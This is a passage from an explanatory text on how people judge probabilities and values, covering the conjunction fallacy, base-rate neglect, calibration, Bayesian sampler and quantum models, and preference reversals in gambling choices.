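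Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had built their problems to produce the error, so their percentages can't show how common it is in ordinary thinking. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, looked at a wider range of judgements. For example, someone who is 60% confident of a claim must be at least 60% confident that either it or some other claim is true. A random answer between 0% and 100% would obey this rule 40% of the time. People did better than random answers on every type of inference studied, except in the kind of context that produces the conjunction fallacy. However, people can do better than random answers and still contradict themselves fairly often.

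### Descriptions, base rates and evidence

The probability people give an event can also change when its description becomes more detailed without changing its meaning. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Psychologists call this an *unpacking effect*. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives another example: people judge "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" to have a different probability from "a lawyer". Estimates can rise when the description names common kinds and fall when it names rare ones.

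*Base-rate neglect* is a failure to account for how common something was to begin with. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973) told one group of people that a set of descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups used these proportions correctly when asked about a person they knew nothing about. They then read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability who was well liked by his colleagues. This description doesn't help to tell an engineer from a lawyer, so the first group should still have put the probability that Dick was an engineer at 70%, and the second group at 30%, but the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

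Most of the gynaecologists in the first section made a similar mistake when they thought that a positive test meant an 80% to 90% chance of cancer. People also make it in a well-known problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. When Ward Casscells and colleagues (1978) put the problem to students and staff at Harvard Medical School, 18% gave the right answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

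Other experiments found people changing their minds too little. Ward Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, described two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter chooses a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Four of the reds cancel out the four blues, leaving

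(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1,

or a probability of about 0.97. Most people say something between 0.7 and 0.8. An answer of 0.7 would have been right after a single red chip. Edwards estimated that it takes between two and five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should.

These errors go in opposite directions. People ignored the base rate when they were given an uninformative description of Dick, but they gave too little weight to the chips. Telling people to pay more attention to new evidence would therefore improve some of their answers and worsen others.

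### Counting people instead of calculating percentages

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage blamed much of the trouble on percentages. They proposed giving people *natural frequencies* instead, which are counts of cases like those in the first section's breast cancer example.

In early studies, people did much better with natural frequencies (counts) than with probabilities. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments, 48% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities, according to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that 72% of people solved the Harvard disease problem when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote it using counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems given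 in probabilities and 45% given in counts.

In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis of 20 years of this research, covering 35 studies by the count in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. On average, 4% of people solved the problems in probability format and 24% solved them using natural frequencies, so 76% still failed with the easier version. In an earlier report on the same project, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), McDowell and Jacobs found that the advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both versions came with pictures.

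Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked people to write down their working to see where they went wrong. Many had turned the counts back into percentages and then got stuck on the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suspect school is partly responsible, because German pupils spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities and may think that counting isn't proper mathematics.

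*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews studies in which people learned to solve these problems in either format and retained the skill. Visual aids help, and people who are good with numbers do better. A few people reliably solve the percentage versions without help. So the low scores are not a fixed limit of the human mind, and the percentage format alone doesn't explain them.

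Natural frequencies change the task as well as making it easier. The counts already include the base rate, so someone solving the problem can ignore it. In the breast cancer example, they only have to compare the nine positive tests from women with cancer with the 89 from women without it. The solver has to pick out the relevant groups, but doesn't have to start with a credence and revise it. A doctor who sees a patient with an odd combination of symptoms usually doesn't have such counts.

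Counts may help with the conjunction fallacy mainly by making it obvious that one group lies inside another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. When a new group answered both questions in the form "how many of the 100 participants", only 25% did so. Chandrashekar and colleagues also used counts, but each of their participants saw only one description of Linda, and the effect still appeared.

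### How often people are right

The simplest tests of calibration use questions with two possible answers. People choose an answer and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Researchers plot the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, and this *calibration curve* is a diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated person. In the studies that Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed in 1982, the curve was usually too flat, and people who said they were certain were typically right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions, and people were often underconfident on very easy ones.

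Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the quizzes were unfair. A person judging which of two German cities is larger might ask which has a famous football team. This is generally a good clue, but a quiz-writer looking for interesting questions will tend to pick cases where it misleads. When they drew pairs of large German cities at random, average confidence was 71% and people got 72% of the answers right. On a standard set of general knowledge questions, their participants were overconfident by about 14 percentage points. Choosing questions at random doesn't appear to reduce the conjunction fallacy, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how people's sense of quantity relates to their probability judgements.

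People do worse when they have to give a range. If someone gives 90% ranges for the length of the Nile, the year of Mozart's birth and many other quantities, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker (1992) gave a ten-question quiz of this kind to more than 2,000 people and reported that more than 99% were overconfident. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had earlier asked Harvard business students for 98% ranges, and more than 40% of the true values fell outside them. After feedback, the students widened their ranges, but not nearly enough.

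Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market from chief financial officers. Only 36% of the actual returns fell inside the executives' 80% ranges. This figure is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone surveyed at the same time was predicting the same return, and one crash could make most of them wrong together. But an unlucky decade can't explain why their ranges were also much narrower than the market's past volatility would justify.

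Some professions do far better. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Gideon Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players were almost perfectly calibrated about whether a contract would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Doctors did much worse in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981). Among patients who came in with a cough, most of those the doctors thought very likely to have pneumonia did not have it.

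Feedback is a plausible explanation. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and knows by the next morning whether it rained, and a bridge player learns the result within minutes. A doctor sees a great variety of cases and may never learn what was wrong with a patient who gets better at home or goes to another doctor. She may also have a reason to exaggerate the probability of pneumonia, since missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Her answer would then reflect how bad a mistake would be as well as her credence. The benefits of feedback are also limited. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people on quizzes, nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over only partly to other tasks.

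### Are coherent people more accurate?

Joyce's argument in the last section gives incoherent people a reason to want coherent credences. It doesn't imply that the more coherent of two people will be more accurate. Earlier studies of doctors and economists found little connection between coherence and accuracy.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) looked for a link between the two among 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts recruited through an online forum for professional players. In the most popular form of poker, the dealer turns three cards face up for all the players to use. Participants had to estimate, for example, how many times in 1,000 those cards would be of one suit, two suits or three. Since exactly one of these must happen each time, the three answers should add up to 1,000. The gap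 between the total and 1,000 shows how much money a bookmaker could take from someone who bet according to her answers.

On average, all three groups overestimated the probability of the rarest outcomes and underestimated that of the most common ones. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups. Within each group, the more coherent individuals also tended to be more accurate. So that the method itself would not produce this result, Zhu and colleagues compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations calculated for each group, 27 were significantly positive among the experts, 25 among the novices and 16 among the amateurs, and none was significantly negative.

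This is good evidence that incoherence matters, because it tends to accompany mistakes about the world. It doesn't show that making someone's answers coherent would make them more accurate. Concentrating harder might improve both coherence and accuracy without either causing the other.

### What a reported number measures

All these experiments assume that the number a person reports is at least close to her credence. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students admitted that the conjunction rule was valid, but explained his answer about Linda by saying, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." He may have had no probability in mind until someone asked for one.

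The answer "50%" is especially hard to interpret. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that many people use it to mean that they have no idea, not necessarily that the event is as likely to happen as not. People give fewer 50s when they can mark a point on a scale than when they have to come up with a number. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans over 50, later asked some people who had given themselves a 50% chance of reaching a certain age what they meant. Most said they were just unsure.

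Even a few such answers can distort an average. Suppose that four fifths of people give a rare danger a probability of 1%, and the rest say 50% because they don't know. The average is 10.8%, and a researcher might conclude that the public greatly exaggerates the danger, although hardly anybody does. Saying 50% to mean "I don't know" can also look like incoherence. Someone who knows nothing about three candidates for one job, and says "fifty-fifty" about each, has given probabilities that add up to 150%. If she meant only that she didn't know, it would be a mistake to treat her answers as betting prices.

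Rounding causes similar problems. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found that most answers in the same American survey were multiples of five or ten. They proposed using each person's other answers to estimate how coarsely she rounds. If she only says 0, 50 or 100, her 50 could mean anything from 25% to 75%. If she uses all the multiples of ten, her 60 probably means something between 55% and 65%. They therefore replace each answer with a range, which represents what the researcher knows about the answer. The person may have rounded an exact credence, or her credence may have been vague to begin with, and researchers can't tell which from the rounded answer alone.

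Rewards don't always make people's reports more accurate. *Reducing cheap talk?*, a 2025 study of paying people for accurate judgements of their own memory, cites Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 studies. They concluded that payment helps only when it makes people try harder and the extra effort improves their answers. In a handful of studies, people who were paid did worse.

A proper scoring rule is meant to avoid this difficulty by giving people their best expected score when they report what they believe. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular version in which the score determines a person's chance of winning a fixed prize. They told participants the probabilities of the events, so the honest answer was clear. Suppose 20% of the balls in an urn are red, and someone has to report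 the probability of drawing a red one. With the Brier formula from the first section, her chances of winning are as follows.

| Her report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if not red | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting her true belief gives her the best chance of winning, but reporting 30% lowers that chance by only one percentage point overall. It raises her chance by 15 points if the ball is red and lowers it by only five if it isn't. Someone who compares these changes but forgets that red is unlikely may think 30% is the better report. Danz and colleagues found that participants who received full information about the incentives reported falsely more often than those who did not, and that their false reports were mostly too close to 50%. When they offered people a direct choice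 among the rewards, without asking for a probability, most failed to choose the one that gave them the best chance of winning.

Proper scoring rules lead an ideal Bayesian agent to report its true beliefs because it maximises expected utility. The participants in this experiment knew the probability but reported a different one, so their errors came from how they responded to rewards rather than from what they believed. A researcher who didn't know the probability could easily have mistaken these errors for underconfident beliefs.

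## Are people Bayesian reasoners underneath their errors?

In the urn experiment at the end of the last section, people who knew a probability often reported a different one. People with coherent opinions can therefore give incoherent answers. Some psychologists argue that people's underlying probabilities are generally coherent, and that errors arise when people recall examples, imagine cases or turn an impression into a number.

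Tversky and Kahneman had explained the errors differently, arguing that people judge probabilities by *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often work well but sometimes go badly wrong. One is *representativeness*. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller, so the longer description seems more probable. Another is *availability*, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People think more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. If people rely on such rules, there may be no coherent probabilities underneath their answers.

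### Miscounted memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that a person estimates a probability by counting the cases she remembers, and that she sometimes miscounts. Suppose she remembers 100 days, of which 30 were rainy, and misreads one memory in ten at random. On average she will count 27 of the 30 rainy days correctly and mistake seven of the 70 dry days for rainy ones, so she will report 34%. If the true proportion in her memory is *p* and the chance of misreading a memory is *d*, her average report is

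*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

Random errors don't cancel out here, because when rain is rare there are more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than the other way round. With the same misreading rate, a probability of 90% becomes 82%, while 50% stays the same. Random noise therefore pulls reports towards the middle of the scale, which resembles the overcaution Edwards found in his poker chip experiments.

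The theory also explains why splitting an event into parts raises the total. Each part adds its own *d*, so the reports for *n* separate parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the report for the whole. In the last section, splitting deaths from natural causes into three kinds raised the total by 15 percentage points, which is what a misreading rate of 7.5% would produce. The reports for an event and its opposite should still add up to 100% on average, and most studies have found that they do.

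Random errors in judging probability can produce the conjunction fallacy. If a person remembers or imagines almost as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, she will often estimate that feminist bank tellers are more probable. But if she misreads both kinds of case equally often, she will make this error at most half the time, and 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students made it on the Linda problem. Costello and Watts reply that this problem is unusual and that experiments with clearer wording find rates between 10% and 50%.

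Chandrashekar and colleagues' results are harder to explain in this way. The group asked about feminist bank tellers gave an average estimate almost twice as high as the group asked about bank tellers. Noise that affects both judgements equally can put individual answers in the wrong order, but it can't reverse the averages. A later version of the theory therefore assumes that people misread combinations more often than single events, because there is more to check. For example, suppose the true proportions in memory are 5% for bank tellers and 4% for feminist bank tellers. Misreading rates of 10% and 20% would turn these into average reports of 14% and 22%. This explains the reversal, but a second adjustable rate also lets the theory fit more results whether or not it is true.

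### A sum in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts found a better test in a rule of probability called the addition law, which implies that for any two events

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If we replace each probability with a person's average report, each term contributes a *d*. Two of these are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel. This leaves (1 − 2*d*) times the original sum, which is zero. The table shows this for a misreading rate of 10%.

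| | Proportion in memory | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Wind | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rain and wind | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or wind | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Rain without wind | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Three of the first four reports are wrong, but 0.34 + 0.50 still equals 0.26 + 0.58. In other sums the noise should remain. The reports for "rain and wind" and "rain without wind" ought to add up to the report for "rain", but they add up to 0.44 instead of 0.34, which is too high by exactly *d*.

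Costello and Watts first checked the addition law against the answers of 83 people who had judged the chances of various kinds of Irish weather on a scale from 0 to 100. People committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the *disjunction fallacy*, rating "A or B" below one of its parts, in 51%. Yet the four-part sum averaged 0.66, very close to zero. In a second experiment, with 66 people, it averaged −3.90, and a similar sum that should also have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled these two results to get −0.01, which makes the fit look better than it was, because the theory predicts zero for each sum separately. However, the sums in which noise should remain fitted the theory. Four of them had similar averages, and two others, in which the noise should count twice, averaged about twice as much.

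A heuristic can produce this cancellation without the rules of probability, although Costello and Watts argue that the separate biases would have to happen to balance and that people would need those rules to balance them. Suppose someone guesses the chance of "rain and wind" by starting at the chance of the less likely event and going a quarter of the way towards that of the more likely one. For "rain or wind" she goes three quarters of the way. If she puts rain at 30% and wind at 50%, she will answer 35% and 45%. Both answers break the rules of probability, since the first makes rain and wind together more likely than rain, and the second makes "rain or wind" less likely than wind. But the two answers add up to 80%, as do 30% and 50%, so she still passes the test.

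Other evidence counts against averaging of this kind. On its own it would produce the conjunction fallacy for almost every pair of events, whereas the participants committed it only about half the time. One averaging theory adds random noise to avoid this problem, but it then implies that people with noisier answers will commit *fewer* fallacies. Costello and Watts found that they committed more, with a correlation of 0.57. (They estimated each person's noise partly from the same answers in which they counted fallacies, which may have inflated the correlation.)

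A different problem for the representativeness explanation is that people also commit the conjunction fallacy when they have no resemblance to judge. They commit it when judging imaginary aliens on other planets, and when asked whether Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist, where no one person has to resemble a feminist bank teller.

### One imagined throw

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's *Bayesian sampler* produces similar errors without any misreading. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether she could knock a coconut off its stick with a ball can't calculate the answer, but she can remember or imagine some throws and count the successes. Zhu and colleagues note that an estimate based on only a few throws is unreliable. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli worked out that it would take more than 25,000 cases to be practically certain of coming within two percentage points of the truth.

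Suppose she imagines a single throw, in which she hits the coconut and knocks it off. A simple count would make her certain of success. To avoid this, the Bayesian sampler starts with a prior that treats success and failure alike. Using this prior is equivalent to adding a number β of made-up successes, and the same number of made-up failures, to the cases she imagined. Her estimate after *N* imagined cases is

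(successes + β) / (*N* + 2β).

With β set to 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The reasoner uses the same formula for every question, so her estimates are inconsistent with one another.

| | Simple count | Bayesian sampler | Consistent prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hits the coconut | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| She hits it and it falls | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She hits it and it stays on | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

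The second and third rows should add up to the first. In the Bayesian sampler column they add up to 1 instead of 2/3, because she has given each way of hitting the coconut a whole made-up success. If hitting it gets one made-up success in total, each way of hitting it should get only half. With that correction, the figures in the last column add up.

The Bayesian sampler can nevertheless be more accurate than a simple count. Suppose the thrower's real chance of hitting the coconut is 0.7 and she imagines one throw. A simple count gives her an estimate of 1 or 0, with an average squared error of 0.21. The sampler gives 2/3 or 1/3, which reduces the average squared error to 0.04. The sampler is less accurate when the real chance is extreme. If her chance is 0.99, the average squared error is only 0.01 for the simple count, against 0.11 for the sampler. Someone who faces a wide range of probabilities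 will usually do better by moving estimates toward 1/2, as the sampler does. A simple count wouldn't guarantee coherence either, since people probably imagine new cases for each question.

None of this contradicts Joyce's theorem, from the second section, that for any incoherent set of credences some coherent set is always more accurate. The sampler is better than a simple count, but that doesn't make it better than every coherent method. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent prior would be no harder to calculate with. They suggest that people don't use one because they would have to decide which events are simple and which are combinations, and everyday questions often leave that unclear. For example, it may be unclear whether a coconut that falls off and breaks counts as a success. This guess is plausible, but it is needed only because people's answers are incoherent.

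### Noise or caution?

The Bayesian sampler's average estimate for an event with probability *p* is

[*N* / (*N* + 2β)] × *p* + β / (*N* + 2β).

This is Costello and Watts's formula with *d* equal to β / (*N* + 2β). Someone who imagines eight cases with β set to 1 gives the same average answers as someone who misreads one memory in ten. Imagining only three cases when judging a combination, perhaps because combinations take more effort, is equivalent to misreading one memory in five. These are the two rates that reversed the averages for bank tellers and feminist bank tellers. So we can't tell from the average answers whether people are making mistakes or sensibly allowing for how few cases they have considered.

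Zhu and colleagues compared the two theories using *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance of frost if it is icy. In the noise theory, a person estimates these by dividing one noisy count by another. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines icy days and counts the frosty ones, just as she would for any other question. The two methods give different averages when events are closely linked, so 59 students judged English weather using the pairs "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". Of eight sums of their estimates that should have been zero under the noise theory, seven differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. The Bayesian sampler was also the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the students, compared with 18 for the noise theory.

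This result is not decisive. Zhu and colleagues point out that a noisy counter could also start by imagining icy days, and her average answers would then match the Bayesian sampler's. When they examined the full spread of each person's answers, the Bayesian sampler did better only if they assumed that people imagine few cases. In a second experiment, with 84 students, the noise theory did better once they allowed for 24 or more imagined cases.

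Asking someone the same question repeatedly could help tell the two theories apart. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package* that the theories imply different relationships between a person's average answer and how much her answers vary. Suppose someone considers eight cases and the event happens in none of them. With β set to 1, the Bayesian sampler always gives 1/10. A person who misreads one memory in ten would also average 1/10, but she would sometimes say 0 and sometimes 1/8 or 1/4.

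The number of imagined cases may also explain why the more coherent poker players in the last section tended to be more accurate. In the simulations that Zhu and colleagues ran for that study, simulated people who imagined more cases were both more coherent and more accurate. The simulations also suggested that the link between coherence and accuracy would have been too weak to detect in some earlier experiments, which could be why studies of doctors and economists had missed it.

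### The 2020 election study

Both theories need people to imagine a new set of cases for each question, because someone who pictured the same women when judging "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" could not find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) consider imagining new cases each time wasteful and propose an alternative, the *quantum sequential sampler*. It uses mathematics from quantum physics but doesn't require quantum physics in the brain.

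Its main idea is that considering one question can change the state of mind in which a person answers the next. That state of mind can be pictured as an arrow drawn on paper, and each possible answer as a line. An answer seems more probable the closer the arrow is to its line. After someone reads about Linda, the arrow might be 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", with 50 degrees between the two lines. The theory's formula gives a 3% probability of moving directly to "bank teller". But if the person first thinks of Linda as a feminist, the arrow moves to that line, and "bank teller" is then only 50 degrees away. The probability of taking both steps is 75% × 41%, or about 31%. This matches the intuition that it is hard to picture Linda working in a bank, but easier after picturing her as a feminist.

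Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this idea by asking 325 people for an opinion on one issue, then on another, then on the first again. Under the theory, an intervening question on a suitable issue should make the repeated answer less certain, and they report that the results support this. But the second question may have reminded people of something relevant to the first, which could explain the results without a quantum theory.

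Huang and colleagues recruited 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election and analysed the answers of 1,162 after excluding those who failed an attention check, skipped questions or appeared to be bots. Each person used a slider to make 78 judgements about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. For example, some judged the chance that Biden would win Ohio, that he would win both Ohio and Michigan, and that he would win Ohio if he won Michigan.

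People committed the conjunction fallacy in 59% of possible cases. In 37% they rated a combination as more likely than *either* of its parts, which the arrow theory alone can't explain, because the probability of both steps can never exceed that of the first (31% and 75% in the Linda example). People's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 100% in 72% of cases. They often gave Biden and Trump more than 100% between them in the same state, even though they answered those questions close together. Neither miscounting nor the Bayesian sampler would produce this result, because both imply an average total of exactly 100%.

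The addition law still held on average, which is further evidence that the cancellation is a weak test. If people add five points to every answer, two of the additions cancel the other two. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out a general tendency to exaggerate, which Costello and Watts's theory does not include.

Huang and colleagues deal with the exaggeration by adding a second stage. In this stage, a person starts with no fixed answer and moves step by step towards a number. Her underlying probability pushes the answer up or down, and a general bias can push it further in one direction. They compared the theories using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Lower scores are better.

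| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 718.41 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.94 |
| Step-by-step answers, no quantum effect | 618.32 |
| Step-by-step answers with a quantum effect | 616.53 |

The full theory beats the Bayesian sampler by about 46 points, but nearly 45 remain when the quantum effect is removed. So most of the advantage comes from a better account of how people turn impressions into answers, and an ordinary coherent reasoner could answer in the same way. Adding the quantum effect significantly improved the fit for about half of the individuals, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty. It also slightly improved predictions for combinations that Huang and colleagues had left out when fitting the theory. However, asking about two states in the opposite order made almost no systematic difference to people's judgements of the combination. Huang and colleagues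 can reconcile this with their theory by assuming that people always start with the likelier event, but the study still lacks the most direct sign that one question disturbs another.

There are other reasons for caution. Huang and colleagues had to modify the Bayesian sampler so that it could produce every number on the slider, and a different modification might have fitted better. When they applied both theories to Zhu and colleagues' weather data, the scores were almost equal, at 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum theory. People may also exaggerate more when asked about a bitterly contested election than when asked about frost.

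In the election study, people who did better on a short test of whether they check their first intuition committed fewer fallacies. In a follow-up, Huang and Busemeyer found that the quantum sampler captured this trend better than the other two theories, although it also had limitations.

### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

So far we have considered whether people's probabilities are consistent with one another. A larger research programme investigates whether people also draw the right conclusions from evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. Costello and Watts separate their work from that programme. Their theory concerns simple probabilities, and they say that someone could reason as it describes without following Bayes' rule.

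In a well-known study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to make everyday predictions from a single fact, such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will earn in total. A Bayesian prediction also depends on how lifespans or film earnings are usually distributed. Most men live to a similar age, so the best prediction for an 18-year-old is close to the average lifespan, and it changes little if he is 39 instead. Film earnings vary enormously and have no typical size, so a sensible prediction is a fixed multiple of what the film has already taken. People's typical answers closely matched both patterns, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgements follow optimal statistical principles.

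People's predictions of how long Egyptian pharaohs would reign had the right pattern but were too high. A Bayesian can explain this by saying that people reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs usually reigned. This is a good explanation if researchers measure that belief separately, but if they infer it from the predictions themselves, almost any set of answers could count as optimal.

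Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) called many Bayesian explanations in psychology "just-so stories", because researchers can adjust the priors, the assumed strength of the evidence and the utilities until the behaviour looks ideal. They added that Bayesian theories rarely predict behaviour better than simpler alternatives. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) complained that researchers seldom measure people's environments or mental processes, so little constrains the theories. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013) argued that the published successes depend on which tasks researchers choose and on what they decide afterwards about how people turn probabilities into responses.

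Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, replied that these critics were attacking a mathematical language for the way some people use it. She distinguished *flexible* theories from *vague* ones. A flexible theory can make many predictions, but each setting of its adjustable numbers gives a definite prediction that researchers can test. In John Anderson's Bayesian theory of how people sort objects into groups, for example, one number controls how readily people start a new group, and adjusting it greatly changes the results. Researchers still compared the theory with its rivals across different settings, and some rivals did better.

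Hahn also pointed to theories with no adjustable parameters. In her study with Adam Harris, people judged where a body was likely to be from the reports of several unreliable witnesses. The task fixed all the prior probabilities, so the researchers couldn't choose them to fit people's answers. She gave the 1960s poker-chip experiments as another example.

Her reply shows that Bayesian theories can be testable, but the poker chips are an awkward example for anyone who thinks that people *are* Bayesian. Edwards's participants knew the contents of both bags and saw every chip drawn, but their answers still fell well short of what Bayes' rule required. A Bayesian can explain the shortfall by adding noise or a cautious prior on answers, but the theory then has adjustable parts again. The critics' complaint therefore still applies to particular theories, unless researchers can measure those parts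 independently.

### Finding out how people do it

Bayes' rule works as an as-if model for an economist if its predictions are right, but a psychologist who claims that people actually draw mental samples must also get details right, such as how answers vary and what happens when people hurry.

Averages over many people are poor evidence for such a claim. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results could arise even if each person knew of only two relevant cases, such as the lifespans of two relatives. Individuals would then make quite poor predictions, but their errors would largely cancel out in the group. So the accuracy of the typical answer doesn't show that anyone has a detailed sense of how long people live.

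Changing how many samples people draw would be a better test. Someone with less time should draw fewer samples, so her answers should move towards 50% and her judgements of combinations of events should become less consistent. Psychologists could estimate her number of samples from one task and use it to predict her errors in another. Rewards seem to have a similar effect on choices. When one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, the best strategy is always to choose that one, but many people choose it only about 70% of the time, as they would if they imagined one outcome each time and chose it. With larger rewards they choose the better response more often, as they would if they imagined more outcomes.

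If people reason by sampling, the order of their answers should also show signs of it. Castillo and colleagues describe experiments in which people called out heights as if drawing them from a hat. Each height tended to be too close to the last one, and people rarely repeated themselves. Many computer methods for sampling from complicated probability distributions also move in small steps, so neighbouring samples resemble each other. Moving in small steps could also explain why "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" can seem more probable than "a lawyer", since the examples give the search a good starting point. Nothing in an as-if model predicts either effect.

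Even strong evidence of sampling wouldn't show that people have coherent probabilities stored in their heads. Zhu and colleagues assume that the underlying probabilities are coherent and choose the values that best fit each person's answers, rather than observing them in their experiments. On their account, the brain doesn't represent probabilities at all, and answers depend on a tendency for some cases to come to mind more often than others. Someone who considers eight cases, with β set to 1, can only give answers in steps of ten percentage points. Asked twice how likely her brother is to move abroad, she might say 60% and then 70%, without having learned anything or changed her mind.

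## Can people say how much they value things?

In the first section, the standard gamble gave a holiday in Bangkok a utility of 0.75, on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. A forecaster eventually finds out whether it rained, but no later event can show that Bangkok was worth 0.75. Researchers can only measure the same value in several ways and see whether the answers agree. An ideal Bayesian agent's answers would agree, but people's often depend on how the researcher asks.

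### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male students pairs of bets such as this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it than for the other bet. The table gives the answers for six pairs.

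| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. This is called *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic think it happens because prices and prizes are both in dollars. A person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. She hardly needs to lower the $4 prize but should lower the $16 prize a lot. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the chances of winning.

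In a later experiment, 14 students played for points worth real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one of them, who had chosen a safe bet with a prize of 400 points over a long shot with a prize of 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 points, but his final price for the long shot was 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and then buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, so the trader could start again. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*.

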